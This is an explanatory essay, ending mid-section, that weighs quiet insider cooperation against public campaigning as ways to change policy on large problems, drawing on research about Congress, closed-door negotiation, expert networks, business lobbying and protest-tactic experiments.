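# Quiet Cooperation Versus Public Activism in Solving Large Problems

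## The claim and how it can be tested

Quiet cooperation and public campaigning are two ways of changing how a society deals with a large problem, such as climate change, an epidemic or a dangerous technology. Quiet cooperation means negotiation, drafting, technical advice and joint action among people with authority or expertise who do not seek public attention. Public campaigning means trying to change policy by attracting public attention through protests, petitions, media work and open letters. Some analysts and politicians argue that quiet cooperation solves large, complex problems better. They have made this case at length about US climate policy, and people who work on AI safety now debate the same choice.

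In the spring of 2021, US senators Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, and Tom Carper, a Democrat, wrote a bill to renew federal spending on highways and other surface transportation, a small example of quiet cooperation. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias noted in the newsletter Slow Boring (2021) that Capito's visits to the White House made headlines every time, while hardly anyone noticed the bill, which her committee passed unanimously.

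One example of public campaigning is the Tea Party, a conservative and libertarian movement that held more than 500 rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009, the day tax returns were due. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, put total attendance at between 440,000 and 810,000.

The rallies raised the movement's salience, the attention the public and the press give an issue at a given time. Campaigners nearly always want more salience, while quiet cooperators usually want less. Much of the dispute is about its effects. One worry is polarization, in which opinions on an issue sort along party lines. Another is backlash, in which a campaign shifts opinion, votes or policy against its own cause.

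### Distinctions that travel together and can come apart

People who compare the two approaches usually have several other contrasts in mind. Insiders work through the people who make decisions, while outsiders put pressure on those people from outside their institutions. The work can be invisible or visible, and it can address ministers and their officials or a parliament. Its tactics can be moderate or radical, and its demands modest or large. The typical quiet cooperator is an insider who works politely and out of sight, mostly with the executive, for a modest change, and the typical campaigner is the opposite in each of these respects.

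These contrasts need not coincide, though. Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, defends insider work and concedes that his own argument shifts between several of them. He mentions one campaign group's briefings to British members of parliament, which are more or less an insider's method but have a legislative audience and a fair amount of publicity. The Capito–Carper bill was also legislative, but it was almost invisible to the public.

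The sharpest distinction is between tactics and demands. In *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (2023), Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues sort protests by tactics into those that follow a society's norms (rallies, petitions), those that break norms without violence (sit-ins, blocked roads) and violent ones. They define a radical flank as a group more radical than the moderate body of its movement, where "radical" can describe tactics, demands, or beliefs, language and openness to compromise. The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that such groups have on support for the moderate ones.

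Insulate Britain used radical tactics when its members disrupted British motorways in 2021, but its demand for better-insulated homes was hardly radical. An adviser who privately asks a minister for a worldwide ban on a technology, without telling any journalist, would be making a radical demand by quiet means.

Any test of the claim has to account for how much each group asked for. Suppose that negotiators got what they asked for half of the time and marchers one time in ten. If the negotiators had asked for a new reporting rule and the marchers for the end of coal, those rates would tell us very little about whether working quietly is more effective.

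### Three strengths of the claim

The weak claim is that quiet work is sometimes better. Few people would deny it, and one clear case is enough to establish it. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offer a possible case. They describe how years of slow persuasion and litigation, much of it while public attention was elsewhere, led to the 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept openly gay people out of the American military. But the weak claim doesn't help someone decide whether quiet work is better for a particular problem.

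The conditional claim is that quiet work is better under stated conditions. Bazelon and Yglesias call their version "Secret Congress". They argue that on high-salience issues, the party that controls each chamber decides the outcome and compromise is rare, while on low-salience issues the two parties keep making deals. So advocates who lack the votes to override their opponents should keep their issue from becoming partisan. The exception is that loud partisan advocacy can pass bills if it first produces a landslide election victory. The conditional claim is the easiest of the three to test, because those who hold it must say where quiet work should fail. Bazelon and Yglesias were writing about an American Congress with narrow majorities, though, and their argument may not apply to a treaty conference.

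The general claim is that quiet work is generally better for complex risks. The fullest statement of it concerns climate change and comes from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank. Its founder, Ted Nordhaus, argued in 2019 that advocates should stop trying to make climate change a more prominent issue and instead negotiate decarbonization with the parties concerned, one technology at a time. In 2026 its director, Alex Trembath, welcomed "climate hushing", the habit among Democrats of talking less about the climate, and wrote that maximalist activism can only harm the bipartisan politics that had cut emissions. The Breakthrough Journal's account of his essay calls quiet advocacy the more effective approach, over many years, to passing and enacting climate policy. Opponents disagree, including a writer in The Nation (2026) who objected that Democrats were going quiet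 on climate to concentrate on the cost of living when they could talk about both.

Defenders of the general claim define quiet policy mostly by its content rather than by how it was adopted. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud* (2021), a policy counts as quiet if it goes along with existing institutions and economic growth, works mainly through technology and infrastructure, and disrupts partisanship instead of exploiting it. Evidence that federal research money made solar panels cheap therefore supports research funding. It bears on quiet cooperation only if someone also shows that officials and firms obtained the money discreetly, and that a public campaign could not have obtained it.

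### What a study can measure

"Better" needs an outcome to be better at. Researchers have used a great many. Gulliver, Star and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action*, found 59 different ones in 113 papers. Most fit somewhere on a list that runs from the first effect of an effort to the last:

1. Attention: press coverage, online searches, mentions in parliament.
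2. Opinion: what people tell pollsters about the problem or the remedy.
3. Votes: the choices of citizens at elections and of legislators in the chamber.
4. A law passed, or a treaty or regulation.
5. A law kept and enforced.
6. The problem reduced: lower emissions, fewer infections, fewer deaths.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. After the Insulate Britain protests, mentions of home insulation rose significantly in the press and in Parliament. But researchers estimated only a 10 percent chance that the protests brought the government's insulation package forward by about a year, according to the Commons Library's *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a digest for campaigners of a Yale review of 50 studies. Laws can also be undone after they pass. Teles and Schmitt contrast airline deregulation and American sulfur dioxide permit trading, which both survived strong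 early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, a celebrated bipartisan success that later Congresses gradually dismantled.

Outcomes can even move in opposite directions. Psychologists have found that tactics that win attention often reduce popular support for a movement, a pattern they call the activist's dilemma. If a study measured only attention, a protest that lost support in this way would count as a success.

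The evidence is weaker for items toward the end of the list. In the Yale review, *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, Thomas Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025) rate the evidence that activism shifts opinion and media coverage as strong, the evidence on voting as moderate, and the evidence on policy and emissions as only suggestive. Shuman and colleagues similarly warn that public support for a policy may not lead to its enactment, and that few studies of protest measure both mobilization and policy change.

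Discreet negotiators are not trying to change public attention or opinion, so nobody studying quiet cooperation measures these, and writers such as Bazelon and Yglesias count laws instead. Quiet cooperation and public activism are therefore seldom judged by the same outcome, and a poll result for one cannot be compared directly with a statute for the other.

The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) describes a study that compared the effects of protest and lobbying on emissions. American states with more frequent climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after the researchers controlled for residents' ideology, while the number of environmental lobbying organizations made no significant difference. At face value, this counts against quiet work, but the fund pays for protest and so has a stake in the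 answer. The number of lobbying organizations is also a poor measure of what officials, experts and companies arranged among themselves, and whatever led some states to have more protests may also have lowered their emissions.

### Four kinds of evidence

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to read different accounts and compares their answers. Shuman and colleagues describe one in which participants read about a climate protest that was either peaceful and lawful, disruptive but nonviolent, or violent. The peaceful version raised support the most, though only among Democrats and independents. Because participants were assigned at random, the accounts caused the difference. However, the experiment measures only the opinions people state just after reading a short text, not whether protests change laws.

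A natural experiment uses a chance event in place of random assignment. Madestam and colleagues used rain, because fewer people go to a rally in wet weather, and whether it rains on a particular day is close to random once a researcher accounts for how rainy a place usually is in April. They compared districts where it rained on Tax Day 2009 with districts where it stayed dry, and traced the difference through to the 2010 elections and to votes in Congress. As a check, they repeated the calculation with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none gave as large an effect. The method can be used to study real events and real votes, but it requires a suitable chance event and, in this case, the assumption that rain affected politics only by keeping protesters at home.

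Studies of many cases record the features of dozens or hundreds of laws or campaigns and look for patterns. They can show what usually happens, which a single case cannot. The results are often disappointing. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a synthesis of articles from 68 political science and sociology journals, concludes that most often neither public opinion nor organized advocacy influences policy. It also notes that the articles almost never examine whether their findings generalize, so it is unclear how far to trust the pattern.

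Case histories study one episode closely, using documents and the memories of the people involved. They are the best way to see who persuaded whom, but it is also easy to draw too much from them. Teles and Schmitt compare the campaign for the American health care law of 2010 with the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions, which failed in the same period. Both had years of preparation, a great deal of money, support from business and similar strategies. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck. They add that a tactic that worked once may not work again, because opponents learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it.

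### The selection problem

With all of these methods except the survey experiment, the cases researchers can see are not a fair sample of the cases that happened.

Historians can't calculate a success rate for quiet cooperation because its failures usually leave no record. They can count the agreements that negotiators reached, but not the approaches that went nowhere, such as a memo that a minister's adviser never opened. A failed petition, by contrast, leaves signatures, a date and perhaps a news story.

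Quiet successes are also under-reported, because insiders' access depends on trust and so they keep silent. Charbel-Raphael says about 70 percent of his organization's work is private memos and letters to individual policymakers, and he admits he does not know who was behind many of the official decisions he credits to insiders. Campaign groups have the opposite incentive because they must show their funders progress, and Teles and Schmitt note how many organizations will claim to be the decisive force behind any new law. Nobody knows whether the hidden successes of quiet work outweigh its hidden failures, so it could be more or less effective than it looks.

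Protests tend to occur where support is already rising. The same unobserved preferences that bring people into the street also affect how they and their representatives vote, so simply comparing places with large and small protests would wrongly attribute to the protests a shift that was already under way. Madestam and colleagues chose rainfall for this reason. The comparison of emissions across American states may have the same problem. Controlling for ideology removes some of it, but states can also differ in their industries and power plants.

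A version of the same doubt applies to quiet lawmaking. Perhaps some bills attract no reporters because they offend nobody, and the obscurity does not help them pass. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* raises this objection to the Secret Congress theory and points to the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, which won a bipartisan majority in the Senate despite heavy coverage. Congress wrote much of the Capito–Carper highway bill into that act, so the same provisions count as quiet lawmaking at the committee stage but not on the Senate floor.

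Published studies of campaigns also favor successes. Of the 113 papers that Gulliver and colleagues reviewed, 37 reported complete success, 44 reported some success and some failure, and only 18 reported mostly failure. The reviewers call for more studies of failure. Teles and Schmitt, writing about American politics as a whole, judge that even well-designed and well-funded efforts usually miss their more modest goals. If that holds for environmental campaigns, scholars have studied successful campaigns disproportionately.

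Rain reduces protest turnout at random, which gives researchers a partial way around the problem when they study protests. It is hard to think of a comparable random influence on which ministers get briefed. The evidence on quiet cooperation consists mostly of counts and case histories, which unrecorded failures distort the most.

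## Why quiet bargaining might work, and what it may lose

Much of the case for quiet work rests on theory, since nobody can directly compare its success rate with that of public work. Political scientists have given several reasons to expect legislators, officials and experts to agree more readily when few people are watching. Critics reply that some of these agreements will be bad, and that other agreements will never happen without outside pressure.

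### Party conflict

The best-known reason comes from Frances Lee, a political scientist who studies the US Congress. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), she looked at partisanship in the Senate from 1981 to 2004 and argued that presidents tend to push the parties further apart on the issues they champion. She reasoned that because the president is the most visible member of a party, people come to see a bill the president campaigns for as the president's own. If it passes, the president looks effective and the president's party benefits, while the other party gets little of the credit and may do worse at the next election. Its members therefore have a reason to vote no whatever the bill contains, and a senator might reject one from the White House that she would have accepted from an obscure colleague.

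In *Beyond Ideology*, Lee separates Senate disputes about the proper role of government from disputes that raise no such question. Republicans and Democrats fought over many matters on which liberals and conservatives broadly agree, and Lee attributes many of those fights to competition for power rather than ideology.

Bazelon and Yglesias used this work in their Secret Congress theory, set out in Slow Boring. They add that members of Congress face two incentives. Passing bills lets members take credit at home, which favors deals. But primary voters prefer members who fight the other party to members who bring benefits to the state, so a deal is dangerous if those voters hear of it. On an obscure bill, only the first incentive matters. The Endless Frontier Act, which authorized spending on research and technology, won 68 votes in the Senate in 2021. Bazelon and Yglesias thought no Republican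 would face a primary challenge for supporting it, because voters did not see it as a win for President Biden.

The minority party has another reason to withhold its votes from a famous bill. *Congressional Approval and Party Brands in the U.S. Congress*, which draws on nearly thirty years of surveys, found that approval of Congress falls in the short run as votes on passing bills become more partisan. It rises, up to a point, when bills pass with support from both parties. By refusing to cooperate, the minority can make a bill look like one party's project and reduce what the majority gains from passing it.

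Some bills may be quiet only because nobody is fighting over them, and the host of the Niskanen Center's *Compromise Still Works in Congress and with Voters* summed up the view of Lee and a fellow guest in much those terms. Lee's findings about disputes without ideological content partly address this concern, since something other than the content must have divided the parties there. But her evidence concerns presidents. Bazelon and Yglesias extend the argument to advocacy groups and press coverage, which needs separate evidence. A patients' group doesn't lead a party as a president does, so it may be able to make a bill famous without making it partisan.

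The argument also depends on two parties competing for the same offices. In systems with several large parties, politicians have to cooperate across party lines to win and keep power, and one party's success is not necessarily another's loss.

### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how attention can both help and hurt a bill. Let *s* be the bill's salience, from 0 (nobody has heard of it) to 1 (everyone has). Let *g* be the bill's merit as a particular opposing legislator sees it. That legislator votes yes if *g* is greater than 10*s*, the political harm of publicly helping the other party. Suppose that opponents' values of *g* are spread evenly from 0 to 5. Then those with *g* between 10*s* and 5 vote yes, which is a share of (5 − 10*s*)/5, or 1 − 2*s*. Once salience reaches 0.5, no opponent votes yes.

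Attention also helps, because chamber leaders have little floor time and tend to spend it on matters that people are asking about. Suppose the chance that the bill gets a vote is 0.1 + 0.9*s*.

| Salience | Opponents voting yes | Chance of a floor vote | Chance of passing with a fifth of opponents required | Chance of passing with no opponents required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
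| 0.2 | 60% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the sponsors need a fifth of the opposing party, then 1 − 2*s* must be at least 0.2, so salience can't exceed 0.4. Up to that limit, more attention only makes a vote more likely, so the best salience is 0.4. The bill then has a 46 percent chance of passing, compared with 10 percent under total silence. If the sponsors need half of the opposing party, the best salience falls to 0.25 and the chance to 32.5 percent. A party that needs no votes from the other side does best by drawing as much attention as it can, because its bill is certain to pass at a salience of 1.

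The model has two further results, and the first concerns elections. The sponsors' chance of success is below 55 percent if they need even one opponent's support, and 100 percent if they need none. This difference is a reason for the exception Bazelon and Yglesias make to their advice when loud advocacy produces a landslide.

Second, too much attention is a worse mistake than too little. If salience is equally likely to land 0.1 above or below the advocates' target, aiming for 0.4 gives the bill an average 18.5 percent chance of passing, because half the time they overshoot and it fails. Aiming for 0.3 gives it a 37 percent chance. Under these assumptions, a cautious advocate should aim for less attention than the ideal level.

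The 46 percent does not predict anything about a real bill, because every number in the model is made up and the model omits things that matter. In the model, attention only makes it politically riskier for opponents to vote yes, but public anger can also make it riskier to vote no. The model leaves out lobbyists, and it ignores that journalists and the other party help determine how much attention a bill gets, whatever advocates want. It covers only one vote, so attention cannot win an election and change how many opponents the sponsors need next time. It also treats the bill's text as fixed, though much bargaining consists of changing the text until enough people can accept it.

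### Closed doors

*Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, 2013), a task-force report for the American Political Science Association, gives an example of how changing the terms can rescue a deal. The owner of a service station wants more for it than a buyer will pay. But the buyer will need somebody to work there and the owner needs a job, so both can gain if they add the job to the contract. Negotiators often miss such trades because they assume that whatever one side wins the other must lose, a mistake made by up to 60 percent of participants in studies of bargaining.

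To find a trade of this kind, each side has to reveal what it needs most and what it would give up. The other side may use that information against it, and its own supporters may hear that their representative has offered to give way on something they care about. Repeated dealings reduce the first risk, because a negotiator who exploits a confidence will not be trusted with another. Privacy reduces the second. Negotiators can then suggest ideas they are unsure of, drop them, or admit that the other side has a point. They go back to their supporters only when they have a whole package to defend, including what they gained in return for their concessions.

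James Madison later said that the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret because delegates who had committed themselves in public at the start would have felt obliged to keep their positions for the sake of consistency. The political theorist Jon Elster compared that convention with the French Constituent Assembly, which met in public. He found reasoned argument in the first and a great deal of demagoguery in the second, although the revolution under way in France may partly explain the difference.

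A comparison within one institution is more convincing. Researchers who read transcripts of the Swiss parliament found many more signs of members listening to each other in closed sessions than in open ones. American senators noticed a change when their committees opened meetings to the public after 1976. James Pearson, a former Republican senator from Kansas, missed the old give and take and said that "nobody wants to admit in public that he was wrong."

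The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied letters from lobbyists to European regulators and found, surprisingly, that the letters open to the public contained more appeals to the group's own interest than the private ones. Lobbyists told him this was because an organization's leaders have to please their own members, who may be reading.

The task force's chapter on closed doors calls the evidence for their benefits apparently incontrovertible. But the Swiss transcripts and the lobbyists' letters measure only the quality of the discussion. Better discussion may lead to better laws, but showing that would take a separate study. Such a study would also be difficult. Jane Mansbridge, an editor of the report, told Communique Magazine that researchers can't watch private negotiations, so they have to ask the participants what they remember.

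Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, worked out a mathematical model of bargaining to examine when negotiators do better in private. Voters often can't tell whether their representative is really fighting for them, so a representative they are watching has a motive to prove it by taking a hard line, even if a softer one would get them more. When both sides do this, they can lose a deal that both wanted. The motive is weaker in private, but voters find it harder to catch a representative who is working for someone else.

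*Open- versus Closed-Door Negotiations* has a model in which an audience helps a negotiator who represents a group, as a union leader does. In private talks, the group only votes on the final agreement, but in open talks it can also break off negotiations after the other side rejects an offer. This makes the other side less willing to reject offers, so the negotiator can demand more. In this model, only one of the two negotiators answers to a group. The models are compatible because supporters who might walk out help the side that has them, but endanger the agreement if both sides are performing for a crowd.

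A common complaint about insiders is that without outside pressure they have little to trade. Someone who can do nothing if the other person refuses a request is relying on that person's goodwill. Representatives Henry Waxman and John Dingell, both Democrats, fought over the Clean Air Act for more than a decade. Waxman often asked Dingell to negotiate, but Dingell always refused until a test vote in committee showed him that he would lose on the issue that mattered most to him. Two hours later they had the outline of an agreement.

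Defenders of quiet work can reply that the decisive pressure in this case was a vote count, and that the two men settled the details without an audience. The pressure does not have to come from a crowd. Task-force members recommend "penalty defaults," unpleasant consequences that follow automatically if the parties fail to agree. A court deadline or a regulator's threat can have the same effect. But someone must be able to impose the penalty, and a small group of advisers usually can't.

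Negotiating in private also cannot create common ground where none exists. Cathie Jo Martin, the report's other editor, concedes that legislators sometimes gain more by blocking deals than by making them. She writes that when parties put elections ahead of solutions and deep ideological divisions produce stalemate, political struggle may be a better route to change than negotiation.

### Experts who share a diagnosis

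Unlike the negotiators discussed so far, those working on a technical problem often don't know what they want, which gives experts a chance to influence them. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of professionals with recognized expertise who influence policy on their subject. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project for dealing with the problem.

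The process begins when ministers face an unfamiliar problem and do not know what will happen if they do nothing, so they may not know what their country's interests are. They usually look for help outside their normal channels only after a crisis or shock. Experts then tell them what is causing the problem and which remedies would not work, which narrows the options before anyone chooses. Some experts later take jobs in national agencies or international secretariats, where their view becomes part of routine work.

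If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments start to define their interests in similar ways and can coordinate without one forcing the others. The institutions they set up may keep the cooperation going after the balance of power changes.

According to Haas, members of these networks would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about the cause of the problem, whereas a lobby group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, the special issue separates the scientists who studied whales from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who campaigned against it. Scientists as a whole are not an epistemic community, because members of a profession need not share a political aim. Haas suggests that the followers of Keynes among economists might qualify.

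The contributors tested the idea by comparing policymakers' beliefs before and after experts became involved, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. Haas himself studied the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, found that the Americans who developed the idea of nuclear arms control played a key part in spreading it internationally. These Americans belonged to several factions that had some common ground against shared rivals, so experts apparently do not need to agree about everything.

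Haas accepts that how much influence experts have depends on politics. In the same issue, John Ikenberry studied the postwar economic settlement between Britain and the United States and concluded that the experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Earlier research had found governments no more willing to give up their independence on technical subjects than on military ones. These findings seriously limit the argument, because they suggest that expert cooperation works best on issues that are already quiet. Haas answers that power and interest leave governments a good deal of freedom, especially when leaders are unsure where their interests lie.

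Some leaders consult experts only to justify what they already wanted to do, or to have someone to blame later. Haas thinks that even these leaders can end up with policies they did not intend, because the experts who work out the details may shift those policies toward their own goals.

Haas's theory also allows a role for publicity. He notes that scientific findings can themselves be the shock when news coverage puts the public and politicians under pressure at the same time. Experts may then advise officials discreetly, but publicity created the demand for their advice. A shared diagnosis can also be wrong. Haas warns that common understandings may have serious unintended consequences, and he refers to research on the belief before 1914 that attacking armies had the advantage. Officials in several countries who rely on one network of experts may all make the same mistake, and they may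 hear few objections if the discussion has been private.

### Access, and who gets it

Most advisers do not belong to an international network, and they get access by being useful. Legislators and their staff deal with far more subjects than they can master. Outsiders give them free help, such as research, draft text and advice about who might support a proposal, which political scientists call a "legislative subsidy". An adviser whose figures turn out to be right will be asked again, and may eventually be in the room when officials decide which options to consider. Bazelon and Yglesias recommend this kind of work over hashtags and mass-membership groups.

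This kind of trust depends on repeated contact. Someone who meets the same officials every month has a lot to lose by misleading them once. People who know each other well can also tell whether a refusal is a bargaining tactic or a real political constraint. Studies of negotiation find that a "knowledge broker", a participant the others rely on for facts, can have great influence, but only if the others see the broker as honest and impartial.

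Quiet bargaining can give companies too much influence because they are useful to policymakers. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) found that managers largely wrote the rules on hostile takeovers. In these takeovers, one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers, and mass layoffs can follow. According to *Quiet Politics* (2011), a blog's account of the book, managers relied less on campaign donations than on their strong lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators and journalists to their expertise. Culpepper's main finding, summed up in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that managers' disproportionate influence over an issue shrinks as the public cares more about it.

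This can happen without corruption. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) explains that governments want a healthy economy and need to know what companies require, while companies have technical knowledge that officials lack. Giving business a central role therefore suits both. This is the same exchange of help for access that Bazelon and Yglesias recommend to reformers, except that companies can offer far more help.

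Other research supports this. The political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, he found that it tended to lose unless the public was on its side. In *Frankenstein's Bills*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kellogg (2026) used software to search French, American and European Union laws for sections that had little to do with a law's stated purpose. Such sections were more common where lobbyists spent more, except on issues that drew a lot of public attention. One of his examples is the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act of 1999, an American banking law. Its main purpose was publicly contested, but its provisions weakening the oversight of derivatives went largely unnoticed.

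Kellogg's result is a correlation, and a section unrelated to the rest of a bill can still be good. Yglesias points out that Democrats work climate provisions into almost everything they pass.

Culpepper's rule has exceptions, because quiet politics can also help other groups that take part in the negotiations. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) accepts that Denmark's strongest unions benefit from it, although union members there rejected some private deals after the press revealed who would lose from them.

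Business also does not always lose when a political dispute becomes public. German banks campaigned openly against European rules on how much capital they must hold, and persuaded other firms and trade unions that the rules would make it harder for small companies to borrow. The European Union loosened the rules. Swiss business associations defeated an inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country, but in 2013 they lost a referendum on limiting executive pay, which 67.9 percent of voters supported.

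Yglesias accepts that some causes need public attention. His first example in Slow Boring's *Is Quiet Climate Policy Enough?* (2021) is banking. After the financial crisis the public was furious with banks, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a sweeping reform that needed three Republican votes in the Senate. Then attention moved elsewhere. Congress repealed parts of the act, some with votes from both parties, and regulators softened some of the rules. Yglesias argues that banks lose loud debates because most people distrust them, while quiet debates are decided on tedious technical questions that bank lobbyists understand better than anyone else.

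His second example is marijuana. Legalization is popular, but no powerful interest group cares much about it and politicians find the subject slightly disreputable, so they do nothing when left alone. When campaigners force the question onto the agenda, legalization tends to win.

Dodd–Frank is awkward for the party-conflict argument, because it was famous and still won opposition votes. Public opinion about banks may help explain why. In *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee (not the Lee of the party-conflict theory above) reported a 2018 survey that found no significant relationship between the party Australians supported and their views on financial regulation. For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024) ran survey experiments with 27,673 people in six countries and showed some of them news reports about bank scandals. The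 reports generally increased support for regulating banks. These surveys measure only opinion, which is not enough on its own to pass laws.

In the case of Dodd–Frank, though, Culpepper and Lee's *The Art of the Shitty Deal* describes how anger may have affected Congress. Televised hearings gave reporters a simple story about how the investment bank Goldman Sachs had made money during the crisis, and its chief executive became the face of the industry. A Prospect review of Culpepper and Lee's later book explains that such a scandal can make it embarrassing, at least for a while, for the lobbyists' allies in the legislature to obstruct reform.

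Karpf, in *Book Review*, stresses that the scandals in that book have the most effect when they do not fit existing party lines. If so, whether attention helps depends on whether it makes people think of their party or of a culprit whom both parties dislike. The invented model above covers only the first case. In the second, voting yes would become politically easier as salience rose, and a reformer who needed opposition votes should seek as much attention as possible.

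Yglesias applies a similar test to climate change and reaches the opposite conclusion. He cites a poll in which 69 percent of Americans wanted aggressive action but only 34 percent would pay another $100 a year in taxes for it. He argues that politicians and wealthy donors care more about the climate than ordinary voters do, so advocates lose by moving the decision to voters. His examples imply that advocates on any issue should work quietly when insiders are friendlier to their cause than the public is, and campaign publicly when the public is friendlier.

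That rule is about how to win, not who ought to decide. Following it means staying silent in the cases where voters would be least likely to approve.

### Accountability

Voters can hold representatives to account only if they know what the representatives did. Private meetings make this harder, and Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues, who favor them, acknowledge that they may violate democratic principles. Negotiations may also harm people who are absent from them. Martin mentions future generations, people with insecure jobs and people who do not vote. When two countries settle a trade dispute at the World Trade Organization, they first consult in private, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this lets them make deals that harm other countries.

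One reply is that legislators could keep the talks private and still publish a full explanation of the outcome and the reasons for it. Mansbridge and Martin's report describes an experiment in which people did not see a decision as significantly more legitimate when the whole process was open than when they received a careful explanation afterward. For many decisions, citizens may need only an honest explanation.

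This reply assumes that the published reasons are honest. If a legislator gave way to a powerful company, the published reasons are unlikely to mention it, and often only a record of what people said in the room would reveal it. Secrecy is therefore more dangerous where money already has a strong influence on politics. David Stasavage found that demands for openness in Britain and the United States came in periods when people especially feared that their representatives were biased. In calmer periods the public accepted closed sessions.

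The report suggests that private negotiation is easiest to defend when citizens have discussed the arrangement and agreed to it, as they more or less have for military operations and for central banks that set interest rates. Such agreement is much harder to reach for ordinary laws, because the more controversial a law is, the more people want to know how it came about.

Simply opening the meetings may not help either. *Negotiating with Your Mouth Full* examines three decades of talks in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. It argues that when formal meetings open to the public, negotiators have reason to move the sensitive discussions into informal breaks. The public could then watch the meetings but would miss those discussions.

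Publishing the records later is a compromise that suits some institutions. The US Federal Reserve keeps its deliberations private because immediate disclosure would disturb financial markets, a reason that no longer applies once the information stops affecting them. Since a 2011 lawsuit it has also had to name the firms it rescued in the financial crisis. Legislators want privacy for a different reason: they speak more freely when their own voters aren't listening. A senator who expects the transcript to appear before her next election has much the same motive to posture as one speaking to a full gallery.

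## Survey experiments on protest tactics

One argument for quiet work is that a public campaign can turn people against its cause. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this with survey experiments about protests ranging from peaceful marches to riots.

### The activist's dilemma

Much of this research builds on six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) reported in *The Activist's Dilemma*. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The researchers called a protest action extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so the term covered both vandalism and blocking a highway.

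In all six experiments, people who read about more extreme actions supported the movement less. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Participants' own politics made little difference to these effects. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, describes two examples. Conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less after reading that the activists had blocked a clinic entrance. Liberals supported anti-Trump protesters less after reading that the protesters had stopped cars full of Trump supporters from reaching a rally.

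The researchers traced the lost support to weaker identification, meaning that people felt less similar to the protesters. In three of the experiments they tested a longer chain, in which readers judged the extreme action immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less, and so supported it less. The order of these steps is uncertain because the researchers measured these feelings but did not manipulate them. People may, for example, identify less with a movement because they have stopped supporting it.

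Activists don't seem to expect any of this. In a pilot study of 121 activists by the same researchers, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. They thought such tactics would increase public support.

The other half of the dilemma is that extreme action attracts attention and puts pressure on institutions. Feinberg and colleagues took this claim from earlier research, and their own experiments measured the loss of support. In *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020), Feinberg acknowledges that it is tricky to find a level of disruption that gets attention without losing supporters. The researchers suggest that a young movement could use extreme tactics until people notice it and then switch to moderate ones, but this is conjecture because they did not follow any movement over time.

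Most of these experiments compare an extreme protest with a moderate one and have no control group of people who read about neither. If support is lower among those who read about the extreme protest, that protest may have lost supporters, or the moderate one may have gained them. The difference matters to anyone choosing between a march and a private meeting, because a private meeting neither gains nor loses public support.

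Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 earlier results, covering 4,598 participants, in a meta-analysis titled *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*. Nonviolent movements received more support than violent ones, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.25. This means that the difference in average support was a quarter of the typical spread of answers within a group. About 57 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had read about a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than one who had read about a violent movement.

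In the pooled studies that had a control group, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17, and violence lowered it by only 0.03. The first figure narrowly missed statistical significance. Taken at face value, the two figures suggest that most of the gap comes from peaceful protest winning people over rather than from violence driving them away. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones, so the true gap is probably smaller than 0.25.

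The meta-analysis does not settle what effect road blockades have. Orazani and colleagues counted as nonviolent any tactic not meant to harm opponents or their property, including blocking roads and peacefully occupying government buildings. Their nonviolent category therefore includes several tactics that Feinberg and colleagues called extreme.

### Do radicals help moderates?

A movement usually contains several groups. An extreme group that loses support might make its moderate allies look reasonable by comparison or guilty by association.

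Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a movement's radical flank affects support for its moderate groups. They ran two online experiments with Americans, one on animal rights (1,116 participants) and one on climate change (1,656). Participants first read about one group, whose tactics and agenda the researchers varied separately. They then read about a moderate group, described in the same words to everyone.

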